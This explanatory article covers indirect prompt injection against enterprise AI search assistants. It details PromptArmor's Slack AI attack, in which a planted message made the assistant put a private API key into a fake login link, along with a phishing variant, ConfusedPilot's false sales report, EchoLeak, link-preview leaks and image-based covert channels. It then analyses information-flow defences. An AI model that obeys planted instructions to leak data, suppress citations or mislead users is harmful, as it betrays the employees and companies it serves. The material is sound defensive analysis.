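# Prompt injection in enterprise AI search: how text planted in shared content can expose private data

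## What is an enterprise search assistant, and how can a document give it orders?

An enterprise search assistant is an AI system that answers employees' questions from their organisation's messages, files, emails and connected services. Examples include Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack AI, Google's Gemini Enterprise and the "company knowledge" mode of ChatGPT. When an employee types a question, the system searches the material that employee is allowed to read, and a language model writes an answer from the results, usually with links to the originals.

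Prompt injection is an attack on systems built around language models. An attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or developer. In enterprise search, the attacker can write a message or document, leave it where the search will find it, and wait for an employee to ask a question that retrieves it. This is dangerous because the same search also retrieves material that the employee is allowed to read but the attacker is not.

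### From question to answer

Most of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to write the answer from. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced the technique in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026). It lets the model use information that isn't in its training data, such as last week's emails from a client.

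*Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of the feature, gives an example. An employee has a client call coming up and asks for a briefing. ChatGPT writes one using recent messages from the account's Slack channel, emails with the client, notes from the last call in Google Docs, and any support tickets that have escalated since the last meeting.

Four services hold that material, and the assistant needs a link, called a connector, to search each one. In Google Cloud's design for custom connectors, the connector fetches documents along with their metadata and permissions, converts them to a common format, and updates the copy on a schedule. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains that its assistant keeps no copy of outside data in its databases and instead queries Google Drive and GitHub when a user asks a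 question. Google Cloud lets administrators pick either approach. The choice makes little difference to prompt injection, since the same text reaches the model either way, but it could affect cleanup. Google's incremental updates only add and change documents, so a hostile file deleted at the source could stay searchable until the next full update.

Where the system does keep an index, it first cuts long documents into chunks, passages that it can index and retrieve separately. Mu and colleagues note that big chunks bury the main point, while small ones break up the meaning. A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so the search can find relevant passages even when their wording differs from the query. In Microsoft's example, an employee looks for an email in which a colleague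 praised a vendor's design work, and the search also finds messages with words like "elated" or "amazed".

Before passing any text to the model, the system filters search results by permission, so that it retrieves only items the person asking is allowed to read. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes how one service does this. The index stores, with each document, a list of the users and groups who may read it. Each query carries a token that identifies the employee. The service looks up the employee's groups and adds a filter to the query, which lets a document through if its list includes the employee or any of those groups. If the token is missing, the service returns only documents open to everyone, and if the permission lookup fails, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. The engineering is generally careful, although for SharePoint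 files the service supports only 1,000 permission entries and may not enforce any beyond that. Slack applies the same principle to its own messages, and it searches outside services with an authorisation that the employee has granted. The filter does not stop the attack because it checks only who may read a passage, not who wrote it.

The system picks the permitted chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. Another model often re-orders these candidates, and the system keeps only a handful. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) used five in their experiments for *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*. Some assistants search several times for one question, as ChatGPT's company knowledge can.

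The system now combines its instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved passages into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one answer. Microsoft calls this a "grounded prompt". The model writes its answer from the context, and the interface formats the answer and adds citations, which in Slack let the reader jump to the source message. Depending on the product, the interface may also display links and images that the model has written into the answer, and displaying them can allow stolen data to leave the system.

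### One stream of text

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The developer's instructions, the employee's question and a stranger's email are all part of that sequence. Developers tag each part as coming from the system, the user or an outside source. They also train models to rank these roles, so that the model can use outside content in an answer without following any instructions it contains.

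The tags are a weak signal. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put identical passages of web text in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. When they then tested text whose style didn't match its tag, the classifiers mostly identified passages that sounded like a user's request as user text, even inside the tag for outside content. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That correlation could have other causes. But when Ye and colleagues reworded one kind of attack to keep its argument and remove its imitated style, its success rate fell from 61% to 10%, so the style evidently accounted for much of its success.

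Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into a field such as a web form, and the database runs them. The developer Simon Willison recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he named prompt injection after this attack because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it can never run the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate input for data, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

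### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the user types the hostile instructions. For example, an employee might try to get the assistant to break its content rules or reveal its system instructions. Many people think of prompt injection this way, and Willison complains that this view leads developers to dismiss the problem as chatbots saying embarrassing things. Direct injection is the smaller worry in enterprise search. The search still returns only what the employee is allowed to read, so the attack exposes little that they couldn't open themselves.

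Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which the instructions reach the model through content it processes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat that line as part of its task. The recruiter has done nothing unusual, but a model that follows the candidate's instruction does so with the recruiter's access.

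Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the indirect form of prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* in February 2023. Until then, they noted, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They tested a chat application they had built on OpenAI's models, with mock tools for search, email and contacts, and Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. For the Bing tests, they hid instructions in the code of a web page that the chatbot read through a browser sidebar. In one session, a researcher playing an ordinary user asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then began asking personal questions, learned that the user was a journalist, obtained a name, and used it to urge the user to follow a link. The hidden instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and they did not specify tactics. Greshake and colleagues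 also found that Bing's filter caught instructions when a user typed them but missed the same instructions when they came from a web page.

These were demonstrations. The paper reports no success rates for them, and the email application used prepared content and was not connected to real systems. Still, they matched the later enterprise case quite closely, including an assistant that reads a hostile email, looks up private data and sends it on.

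Researchers have since found the weakness in many commercial products. By June 2025 Willison had listed more than a dozen, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Slack in August 2024 and Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. He adds that the vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left rather than by making the model better at ignoring the instructions. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software security risks, ranks prompt injection first for applications built on language models. On 5 December 2026, Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) described three more methods of attacking Copilot, all of them "zero-click", meaning that the victim need not open or click anything.

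### Three conditions for data theft

A model that follows an attacker's instructions does limited damage if it has no access to private data or no way to send that data out. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

Enterprise search meets the first condition by design, because its purpose is to search private data. It meets the second because some of the text it retrieves comes from outsiders. In the client briefing example, the client wrote some of the emails and customers wrote the support tickets. Both enter the same context as the internal Slack channel and the call notes, without anyone breaking in. Other products draw on more sources. Microsoft describes Copilot as using an employee's emails, files and chats, along with attached content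 and the open web. OpenAI's company knowledge could not search the web at launch, which removed one source of untrusted text but left the emails and tickets.

The third condition is easier to miss because a search assistant seems only to display answers. Slack sensibly requests only read access to the outside services it searches, so the assistant can't, say, change a file on Google Drive. But Willison counts even a link as a way to send data out, because a web address can carry extra text at its end. If planted text, the passage that carries the attacker's instructions, gets the model to write a link to the attacker's server with a password appended, the password goes to that server when the employee clicks. An image can be worse, since software commonly loads images without a click. Any such route is called an exfiltration channel. An assistant that displayed only plain text, without links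 or images, and had no tools that contact other systems would come close to not meeting the third condition, but few buyers want search results without links.

### Who can plant the text

A colleague could plant the text, since anyone with an account in the company's workspace can usually post a message or edit a shared document. So could anyone who has stolen a colleague's password. In Slack, every member of the workspace can search and read a public channel without joining it, according to a reply from Slack that Willison quotes in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (2024). That post discusses a demonstration in which a message in a public channel could expose a secret from a private one. Such a message can be useful to an attacker even if no one reads it, because the search also covers channels that no one has opened in months.

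An outsider without an account can still send an email or share a file. Microsoft's index covers users' mailboxes, so a stranger's message can become searchable alongside the company's own documents. Chang and colleagues model an attacker who adds a single item to the collection and can see nothing else in it, which is roughly the position of someone who knows one employee's address. Getting that item retrieved for the right question takes further work, but it is possible in practice. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how one outside email could draw private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

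The attacker may also be someone who wrote a web page or PDF and has no contact with the company. An employee might upload the document, or copy a passage from a website and paste it into a question. The hostile part may be invisible to a human reader. Slack's AI search draws on most types of uploaded file by default, although administrators can restrict this. The attacker cannot control who uploads the file or what they ask afterwards, but a popular template or report could reach many companies. If an assistant also searches the open web, as Copilot can, no one needs to upload anything. Anyone who can put up a web page can write text that might end up in the same context as a company's private files.

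## How did a message in a public Slack channel expose a private one?

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that someone with an ordinary Slack account could use Slack AI, Slack's search assistant, to get a secret out of a private channel they didn't belong to. Willison discusses its report, *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, in a post of the same name. The attacker posts one message in a channel of their own, then waits for a colleague to ask Slack AI a question and click a link in the answer.

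The secret in the demonstration was an API key, a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove it has permission to use the service. Anyone who has the key can usually use the service at the owner's expense. The user had posted the key in a private channel with no other members. PromptArmor notes that the attack would also have worked if the key had been in any other private channel or in the user's messages to themselves.

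The attacker created a public channel with no other members in the same workspace (the Slack site that a company's staff share) and posted the planted text there. The user then asked Slack AI for the key. The search found the user's message containing the key and the attacker's message containing instructions about it, and both went into the same context. Slack AI answered with a short error message and a link inviting the user to log in again, and the link's address contained the key. When the user clicked the link, the browser sent that address to the attacker's server, where the attacker could read the key in the logs.

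### What each part of the planted message did

The planted message was a single line that began with the name of the service and the words "API key", followed by a colon. This made it a good match for a question about that key. The line also looked like an answer, with a label first and the value apparently next, which probably helped.

Instead of a value, the message contained an instruction to reply with a particular piece of text, with one word replaced by "the other key." That word was a placeholder, an everyday noun unrelated to the subject. "The other key" meant whatever key the model found elsewhere in its context, so the attacker could write the instruction without knowing any of the secret.

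The rest of the message was the text for the model to output, a fake error and a link. The attacker wrote the link in Markdown, which separates the words a link displays from the address it opens, so the link showed the user only an invitation to log in again. The address led to the attacker's server and ended in a parameter, the part of a web address that passes a value to the site. The attacker had put the placeholder in that parameter, so when the model replaced it with the key, the key became part of the address. A user who simply received the key would have no reason to click, but the fake error provided one, and people are used to being told to log in again.

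The attacker got the model to perform an operation on data the attacker couldn't see, which PromptArmor stresses is different from posting a message that asks colleagues for the key. The attacker never had to query Slack AI, and a query wouldn't have revealed the key, because permission-filtered retrieval would have left the private channel out of the attacker's results.

The attacker didn't need to know that the key existed, either. The message could sit in its channel until somebody asked a matching question, and the attacker lost little if nobody did. The attacker did have to guess which service to name in the message, but an employee who knows what software colleagues use could do that without much difficulty. PromptArmor suspected that a message naming no particular secret might be retrieved too, because the user's question also brought up other messages about API keys. That is plausible,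 but PromptArmor inferred it from the search results and did not demonstrate it.

Later accounts sometimes describe the attack more broadly. *SecAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, describes Slack AI encoding a private group's confidential discussion in a link. PromptArmor's example was an API key, which is short enough to fit easily in a web address. A long discussion would be harder to copy accurately, although a summary might be just as useful to an attacker. PromptArmor also shows only one successful answer for each of its two scenarios and does not say how many attempts it made. The demonstration establishes that the attack was possible, but not how often it would have worked.

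### Why the victim didn't need to join the channel

Slack AI draws on every public channel in the workspace, including those the user hasn't joined, as Stanford tells its Slack users. This helps new employees find answers in channels they have never heard of, but it also let the attacker reach everyone in the workspace with one message. PromptArmor later added a note to its report clarifying that the victim did not have to be in the attacker's channel.

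SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* points out that posting in a public channel raises the risk of detection, since any colleague could read the message. But other people would have to search for a channel with only one member to see it. PromptArmor argues that staff in a large company can't keep track even of the channels they have joined.

### The missing citation

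Slack AI's answer cited only the user's own private channel, even though the attacker's message had supplied all of the answer's visible text. That message also did not appear on the first page of search results, so the user would have had to scroll down, perhaps through several pages, to find it. PromptArmor considers the missing citation a fault in its own right, because Slack AI should cite every message that contributed to an answer.

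The fault would make a real theft hard to trace. A user who grew suspicious after clicking would follow the citation and find a harmless message that they had written themselves. They might not be able to return to the answer either. *How We Built Slack AI To Be Secure and Private* says that Slack does not store search answers on disk, which protects privacy but also removes evidence. Without a screenshot or the user's browser history, the company would have little to connect a stolen key with one line in an obscure channel.

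Slack used to tell customers that AI results "include citations to the source message", but in its 2026 security FAQ it writes that responses "may include" them. The newer wording fits what PromptArmor saw, though it doesn't show whether citations have become more reliable. Audit logs could help investigators more. Slack says every AI action now creates a log entry with the user, the action and the "relevant context". Slack doesn't specify what that context covers, but if it includes every message the search retrieved, investigators could find the planted text without relying on citations.

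### The phishing variant

In PromptArmor's second demonstration, the attacker planted a message about a person instead of a key, instructing Slack AI to answer questions about that person's messages with a link to the attacker's site. This did not steal private data directly. In the example, an employee asks for a summary of everything their manager posted that day, and Slack AI replies with the same kind of link as before, inviting them to log in again.

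This time the address contained no secret, so the attacker would gain little unless the user went on to type a password into the page. This is ordinary phishing, except that the link comes from the company's own search assistant, which an employee may trust more than an email from a stranger. PromptArmor suggests that an attacker could target an executive by naming the executive's manager or an important direct report, since the executive is likely to ask about that person.

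In this case the citation did point to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that Slack AI's citations were "fairly stochastic", meaning partly random. Two answers are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a user couldn't rely on a citation to reveal the attacker.

### Files and link previews

Both demonstrations required an attacker with an account in the workspace and a victim who clicked a link. Slack AI began to include uploaded files in its answers on 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor reported the flaw. Slack excluded images, spreadsheets and objects embedded in documents. PromptArmor had finished its tests by then and had not tested whether a file could let an attacker without an account carry out the attack.

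PromptArmor thought it highly likely that an outsider could attack through an uploaded PDF containing instructions in white text, and advised administrators to restrict file search until Slack had fixed the problem. This reasoning is plausible because text from a file reaches the model in the same context as text from a message. However, Slack could have processed files differently, and only a test would show whether the attack worked. Slack's owner, Salesforce, did not answer SC Media's question about files.

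Link previews could remove the need for a click. Many chat applications automatically fetch a linked page to show its title and a picture, which developers call "unfurling". The fetch sends the same address, including any data in it, to the same server as a click would. The security researcher Johann Rehberger explained this route in Embrace The Red's post *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*. Willison (2024), in a post of the same name, wrote that he hadn't thought of it before reading Rehberger's explanation. Rehberger found that Slack previews links by default, including those in messages that apps post. Developers can turn previews off for their own apps with two settings.

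It is unclear whether Slack AI ever had this weakness. According to Slack's documentation, as quoted by Rehberger, the default applies even to app messages that only one user can see, so showing an answer to one person would not in itself prevent a preview. But in PromptArmor's account, the key was sent when the user clicked, and Rehberger's example concerned apps built on Slack, not Slack AI.

Rehberger demonstrated the leak in 2025 with a different product, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*. The AI company Anthropic had published a connector that let AI applications read and post Slack messages. In the test, a user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's AI application, to analyse a document and post a summary for the team. The document contained planted instructions to take the latest message from one Slack channel, add it to a link and post the link in a private channel.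 When Slack fetched the link's preview, Rehberger's server received the message. A company could reasonably have thought it was safe to let the connector post only in a single private channel, but the preview would still have sent data outside.

Anthropic learned of the flaw on 27 May 2025 and archived the connector two days later without fixing it, although Rehberger could not tell whether the report had prompted the decision. Developers were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. The US government's vulnerability database lists the flaw (NIST, *CVE-2025-34072 Detail*). PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, could also leak data this way through the messaging app Telegram with its default settings.

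### Slack's first reply

After PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August, Slack asked for more information. PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots the next day and warned that it planned to publish, because the problem was serious and Slack AI had just started reading files. On 16 August Slack asked another question and PromptArmor answered it.

On 19 August, Slack said it had reviewed the report and found the evidence insufficient. It said the information in PromptArmor's first video came from a public channel, which any member may search. "This is intended behavior," Slack wrote. PromptArmor published its report the next day so that customers could change their settings.

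Slack's explanation doesn't fit the theft of the key, because the key was in a private channel and the citation led there. It fits the phishing variant better, because that answer cited the attacker's public channel. Slack's reviewers may have been looking at the phishing test, but this is a guess, since PromptArmor doesn't identify what the first video showed. If they were, they would have seen Slack AI answer a question from a public message and cite it correctly, which is how the product is supposed to work.

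Willison thought the reply showed that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. PromptArmor praised Slack's security team for responding promptly and trying to understand the attack, and attributed the disagreement to how new prompt injection was.

Slack and PromptArmor could both be right because they applied different rules. Slack's rule was that its AI uses only data the person asking can already see, and shows the answer only to that person. The attack didn't break this rule, because the user was allowed to read both messages and only the user saw the answer. PromptArmor cared whether someone outside a private channel could obtain its contents, and the attacker did obtain the key. Slack's rule doesn't limit who can write the text that shapes an answer, or where the links in that answer can lead. Slack was correct that the search of public channels had worked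 as intended, but that wasn't a good reason to dismiss the report. Slack deployed a patch a day later.

### The patch and what came after

Slack (2024) deployed the patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor published, and announced it the next day in *Slack Security Update*. Slack said the flaw could, "under very limited and specific circumstances", let someone with an account in the same workspace "phish users for certain data". Slack also said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. In ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, a Slack spokesperson described the flaw as a way to trick a user into sharing sensitive data through a phishing link. Slack did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm to SC Media that it had fixed the same issue, but its reference to a researcher's blog post of 20 August leaves little doubt that it had.

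Calling the theft of the key "phishing" is slightly misleading. In ordinary phishing the victim types the secret into a fake page, but here the model had already put the key in the link, and the victim only had to click it. Slack was right that the attack worked only if the attacker had an account and the victim asked a suitable question and then clicked.

None of these statements explains what the patch changed. Slack's emphasis on phishing links and the speed of the fix suggest that the patch changed how Slack AI handles links, but Slack has not confirmed this. The patch evidently did not remove public channels from the search, since Slack's current guide to AI features still lists them as a source of answers, alongside the private channels and direct messages that a user belongs to. An attacker's message and a user's secret can therefore still end up in the same context.

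As of 2026, Slack calls its protections Slack AI Guardrails. According to Slack, they include safety instructions to the model, "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection, URL filtering to prevent phishing, and checks on the format of answers. Slack may change or block a request or an answer that fails the checks. Content safety filters are also meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech and other harmful material by default. Administrators can make these filters stricter or turn them off, but the other guardrails stay on either way.

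The content safety filters look for attacks in what the user types. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) describes them as analysing user queries, and Slack's *AI Principles* adds that they do so before a query reaches the search feature or Slack's AI assistant, Slackbot. In PromptArmor's attack, the user typed an innocent question, and the hostile instructions were in a message that the search retrieved. A filter that examined only the question would have missed those instructions. Greshake and colleagues found the same gap in Bing Chat in 2023.

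That leaves context engineering and URL filtering as the main defenses against planted text. Slack doesn't explain its context engineering in detail or publish test results for it. URL filtering looks more promising against theft, because it could keep a secret from leaving even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. How well it works depends on the filtering rule, which Slack doesn't publish either. A filter that blocked only known phishing sites would miss a domain the attacker had just registered. A filter that allowed only addresses copied exactly from a retrieved message would stop the key theft, because the model changed the address when it inserted the key. It would still let the phishing link through.

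Slack's assistant can also reach much more than it could in 2024. Through connectors, Slackbot can retrieve designs from Figma, tickets from Jira and customer records from Salesforce. Administrators must approve each connector, and Slack says it will ask the user to confirm every action that writes or deletes data. Confirmation is a sensible precaution against an assistant altering records, but PromptArmor's attack only required Slack AI to read two messages and display a link.

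## Which access rule fails if users see only what they may see?

In the Slack AI attack, the key leaked even though every permission check gave the right result. The system lacked a rule about who may tell the assistant what to do with the passages it retrieves.

Reports of AI assistants exposing data often confuse prompt injection with broken permission checks or overly broad permissions, though each problem needs a different fix.

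### Broken checks, loose permissions and injection

Companies can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps Microsoft Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, Copilot Chat ignored those labels in Outlook's Drafts and Sent Items folders and summarised the emails anyway. Microsoft confirmed the bug and said it had deployed a fix worldwide, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, which dates the discovery to 21 January.

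Microsoft also said that the bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because the user had written the affected emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that these folders presumably held whole threads, including incoming mail, but the user would normally have received that mail too. The OECD incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), goes further than Microsoft and refers to "privacy breaches". By Microsoft's account, the bug broke a rule about what the AI may process, but employees' own read permissions held and there was no attacker.

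An access check can also be out of date, because a search index holds copies of documents, and a copy can remain after the original is deleted. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) deleted documents from SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, and kept asking Microsoft 365 Copilot about them. Copilot continued to answer from a deleted document for about 164 seconds. When they removed the text but kept the document, Copilot continued to use the old text for about 183 seconds. They argue that the same lag could expose a file shared by mistake, even if the owner withdraws access before anyone opens it. They timed only deletions, though, and withdrawn permissions might take more or less time to reach the index.

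When permissions are too broad, the access check works but enforces a bad policy. Suppose someone in HR saves a salary spreadsheet in a folder that the whole company can open. Employees could previously find it only by chance, but now the assistant will find it for anyone who asks about pay. RoyChowdhury and colleagues consider such mistakes very common in companies with thousands of employees. The company can fix this one by correcting the folder's permissions, without changing the assistant.

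Prompt injection can succeed even when access checks work and permissions are no broader than they should be. In the Slack demonstration, the only member of the private channel was the person who should have had access. An administrator could have audited every permission in the workspace and found nothing to correct.

### Hardy's compiler

Security researchers have called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem since 1988. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own or its user's authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes one such program, a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

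Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and named it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file. It was, so the output replaced the billing records.

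Hardy rejected the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to put output in its own directory, but somebody might have a legitimate reason to want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He concluded that the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare added a way to choose, then found that some programs needed more than two authorities.

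His preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have chosen it as the output file.

Capabilities help less in enterprise search, because the employee is entitled to the private message and the assistant needs it to answer. The attacker doesn't have to supply a reference to the message, either; in the Slack attack, a vague description of "the other key" was enough. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They proved that capabilities stop only some of these attacks, and that tracking where data and influence come from can stop the rest.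 Their proofs cover overwriting data but not reading it, so they don't directly apply to theft, though the lesson about tracking origins probably carries over.

A search assistant is also easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, which received the file name in a place meant for file names. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an AI agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on wording, and that the hostile request arrives inside a document or email rather than as an explicit command.

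Recent papers define "confused deputy" differently. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term only where the agent has a permission that its user lacks, as when an employee asks for everyone's salaries and the agent fetches them with administrator access. Permission-filtered retrieval is designed to prevent that. By this definition, Slack AI was not a confused deputy, since the user was allowed to read the key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also includes cases where injected content manipulates an agent into using legitimate authority for the attacker's goal. This broader definition fits enterprise search better. A vendor who claims to have solved the confused deputy problem may have solved only the narrow version.

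### "Scope violation" and borrowed privileges

Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, introduced a newer term, "LLM Scope Violation", when it showed that one outside email could draw private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, uses the term for cases where an attacker's instructions, coming from untrusted input, make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He argues that an "underprivileged email" from outside the company should not be able to relate to privileged data from inside it.

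Ravia compares the model to a suid binary, a Unix program that runs with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever starts it. An ordinary user can run one to do something that normally requires an administrator, such as changing a password, but a badly written one lets that user do far more. In this comparison, the email is the underprivileged program, and the model is the suid binary that reaches privileged data on the email's behalf.

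The comparison with a suid program shows well how the attacker borrows privileges, but it is inexact in two ways. The attacker doesn't start the assistant and has to wait for the employee to ask it something. Also, a programmer can, at least in principle, list what a suid program should accept and make it reject everything else. Nobody knows how to do that for a model that takes ordinary prose as input.

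The definition's "attend to" covers too much if taken literally, because a language model processes everything in its context for every answer. "Explicit consent" is also vague. An employee who asks for a client briefing never consents to each combination of email and file, yet wants the assistant to combine them. Ravia also separates trusted from untrusted at the company's boundary, which would miss the Slack attack, where the planted message came from an account inside the workspace.

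Ravia also calls scope violations a threat unique to AI applications, and his post recommends Aim Labs' own product against them. His comparison with suid binaries, a decades-old hazard, weakens the claim of novelty. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the same attack in terms of standard US government security controls, including least privilege and information-flow enforcement.

Still, Ravia has a sensible reason for wanting a narrower name. "Buffer overflow" covers many kinds of software bug, and he argues that naming one kind, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific defence. "Scope violation" does draw attention to the use of one party's text to get at another party's data, which "prompt injection" leaves out.

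### Who may read and who may influence

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning observed that most access controls govern immediate access to a file but not where its information can go afterwards. Her model gives every piece of information a security class and specifies which classes may flow into which. A result computed from information in classes *a* and *b* takes the combined class *a* ⊕ *b*, the least restrictive class that is at least as strict as both, and may go only where that class may go. For example, a file that mixes medical and financial records may flow only to a destination cleared for both.

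If a passage's security class is a list of permitted readers, an answer that combines two passages may be read only by people on both lists. An answer built from one employee's private message and a public post is therefore private to that employee. The assistant may show it to her, but nothing may send it to an outside server. Denning's rule would have caught the Slack theft when the browser sent the link's address, after the permission filter had run.

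Denning also showed that information can flow without anyone copying it. If a program sets *b* to zero only when *a* is zero, then looking at *b* can reveal something about *a*, even on a run where the program never changes *b*. An attacker could exploit a search assistant in the same way, by planting text that makes it request one image if a contract is worth more than a certain sum and a different image if it isn't. Neither image's address would contain the contract's value, but the owner of the server that receives the request would learn whether it was above that sum.

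All of this concerns confidentiality, or who may read something, whereas integrity concerns who may change or influence it. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which security courses usually call Biba after its author, explains why one label can't cover both. Its example is a military database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, but very few people should be able to change it because emergency planning depends on it. A label that let everyone read the routes wouldn't protect them from sabotage, so the report gives each item a separate integrity level.

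The two also differ in that a program must read a secret to leak it but can introduce unreliable information without reading anything, according to the Purdue University lecture *Integrity*.

### A false sales report

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury et al., August 2024) is an early demonstration of an integrity failure in a real enterprise product. In its example, Eve, a saleswoman, wants to mislead Bob, the sales director. Alice, a regional manager, has written a report showing that sales are rising. Eve writes a similar report with false figures that show sales falling, and shares it with Bob.

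When the researchers planted only the false report, Copilot answered Bob's question about sales by presenting both reports with links to each, so Bob could have seen that something was wrong. The researchers then added the claim that Eve's document took priority over all others, and Copilot gave only the false figures. Another added sentence made Copilot leave out the citation, and one marking the content as confidential made it refuse to answer questions about those sales. Eve could therefore keep Alice's report out of Bob's answers without changing the report itself.

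Eve, the attacker, didn't need to read all the competing documents either. In one test with 500 genuine documents on the subject and five malicious ones, the false answer appeared after 336 seconds when she could read all 500 and after 587 seconds when she could read only half.

These measurements cover how long the attacks took to work and don't establish how often they would succeed. The attacker was always an employee who could share files inside the company, and nobody's private data went to an outsider. The paper claims violations of confidentiality, but its evidence is that the assistant could still use documents for a while after they were deleted, which is a stale check. It showed that someone with no right to change a colleague's document could control what the assistant reported about that document's subject. To steal data, an attacker would need the same influence over the assistant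 and a way to get the data out.

### Asha's note and Mallory's post

Suppose Asha has a note containing a password, and only she can read or edit the note. Mallory, who has an account in the same workspace, has written a public post containing planted text. When Asha asks the assistant for her password, the search retrieves both the note and the post.

| Text | Who may read it | Who can influence it | Read check for Asha |
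|---|---|---|---|
| Asha's private note | Asha | Asha | Passes |
| Mallory's public post | Everyone in the workspace | Mallory | Passes |
| The assistant's answer | Asha | Asha and Mallory | Passes |

Every check in the last column correctly passes. The problem is the answer in the bottom row, which Mallory can influence but may not read. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), a paper on the theory of information flow, has a condition that this row violates. For any attacker, information should be readable by the attacker, beyond the attacker's influence, or both. Asha's note is secret, but it meets the condition because Mallory can't change it. Mallory can change the post, which meets the condition because it is public.

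Mallory uses that influence to leak the password through a link, as in the Slack attack. No read check runs when Asha clicks the link, because the search system has already finished handling her query.

### A stricter rule

An additional rule could let text direct the assistant's use of data only if the text's author may read that data. This rule illustrates what is missing, but it leaves out most of what a real product would need.

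Asha is allowed to read the note, so her question can direct the assistant to find the password and show it to her. Mallory isn't allowed to read the note, so Mallory's post can't determine what the assistant does with it. The assistant could still quote the post to Asha, but it could not put the password in Mallory's link. The theft fails even though the search retrieved both texts and Asha's permissions haven't changed.

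The rule is a rough version of a property called robust declassification, where "declassification" means any deliberate release of secret information. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) informally describes the property as requiring that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches. A program that publishes *p* = *u* × *s*, where *s* is secret and the attacker chooses *u*, violates the property because setting *u* to 1 reveals *s*. Mallory's post corresponds to *u*. Without it, Asha would have received her password and Mallory would have learned nothing.

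In *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021), robust declassification lets a program disclose secrets as long as attackers don't influence whether or what it discloses. Asha could therefore still ask the assistant to send her password to a colleague, though that would be unwise.

However, the rule only protects private data. It wouldn't stop a post that made the assistant display a fake login link with no secret in it, as in PromptArmor's phishing variant. It also wouldn't stop Eve's false figures if Eve were allowed to read Alice's report.

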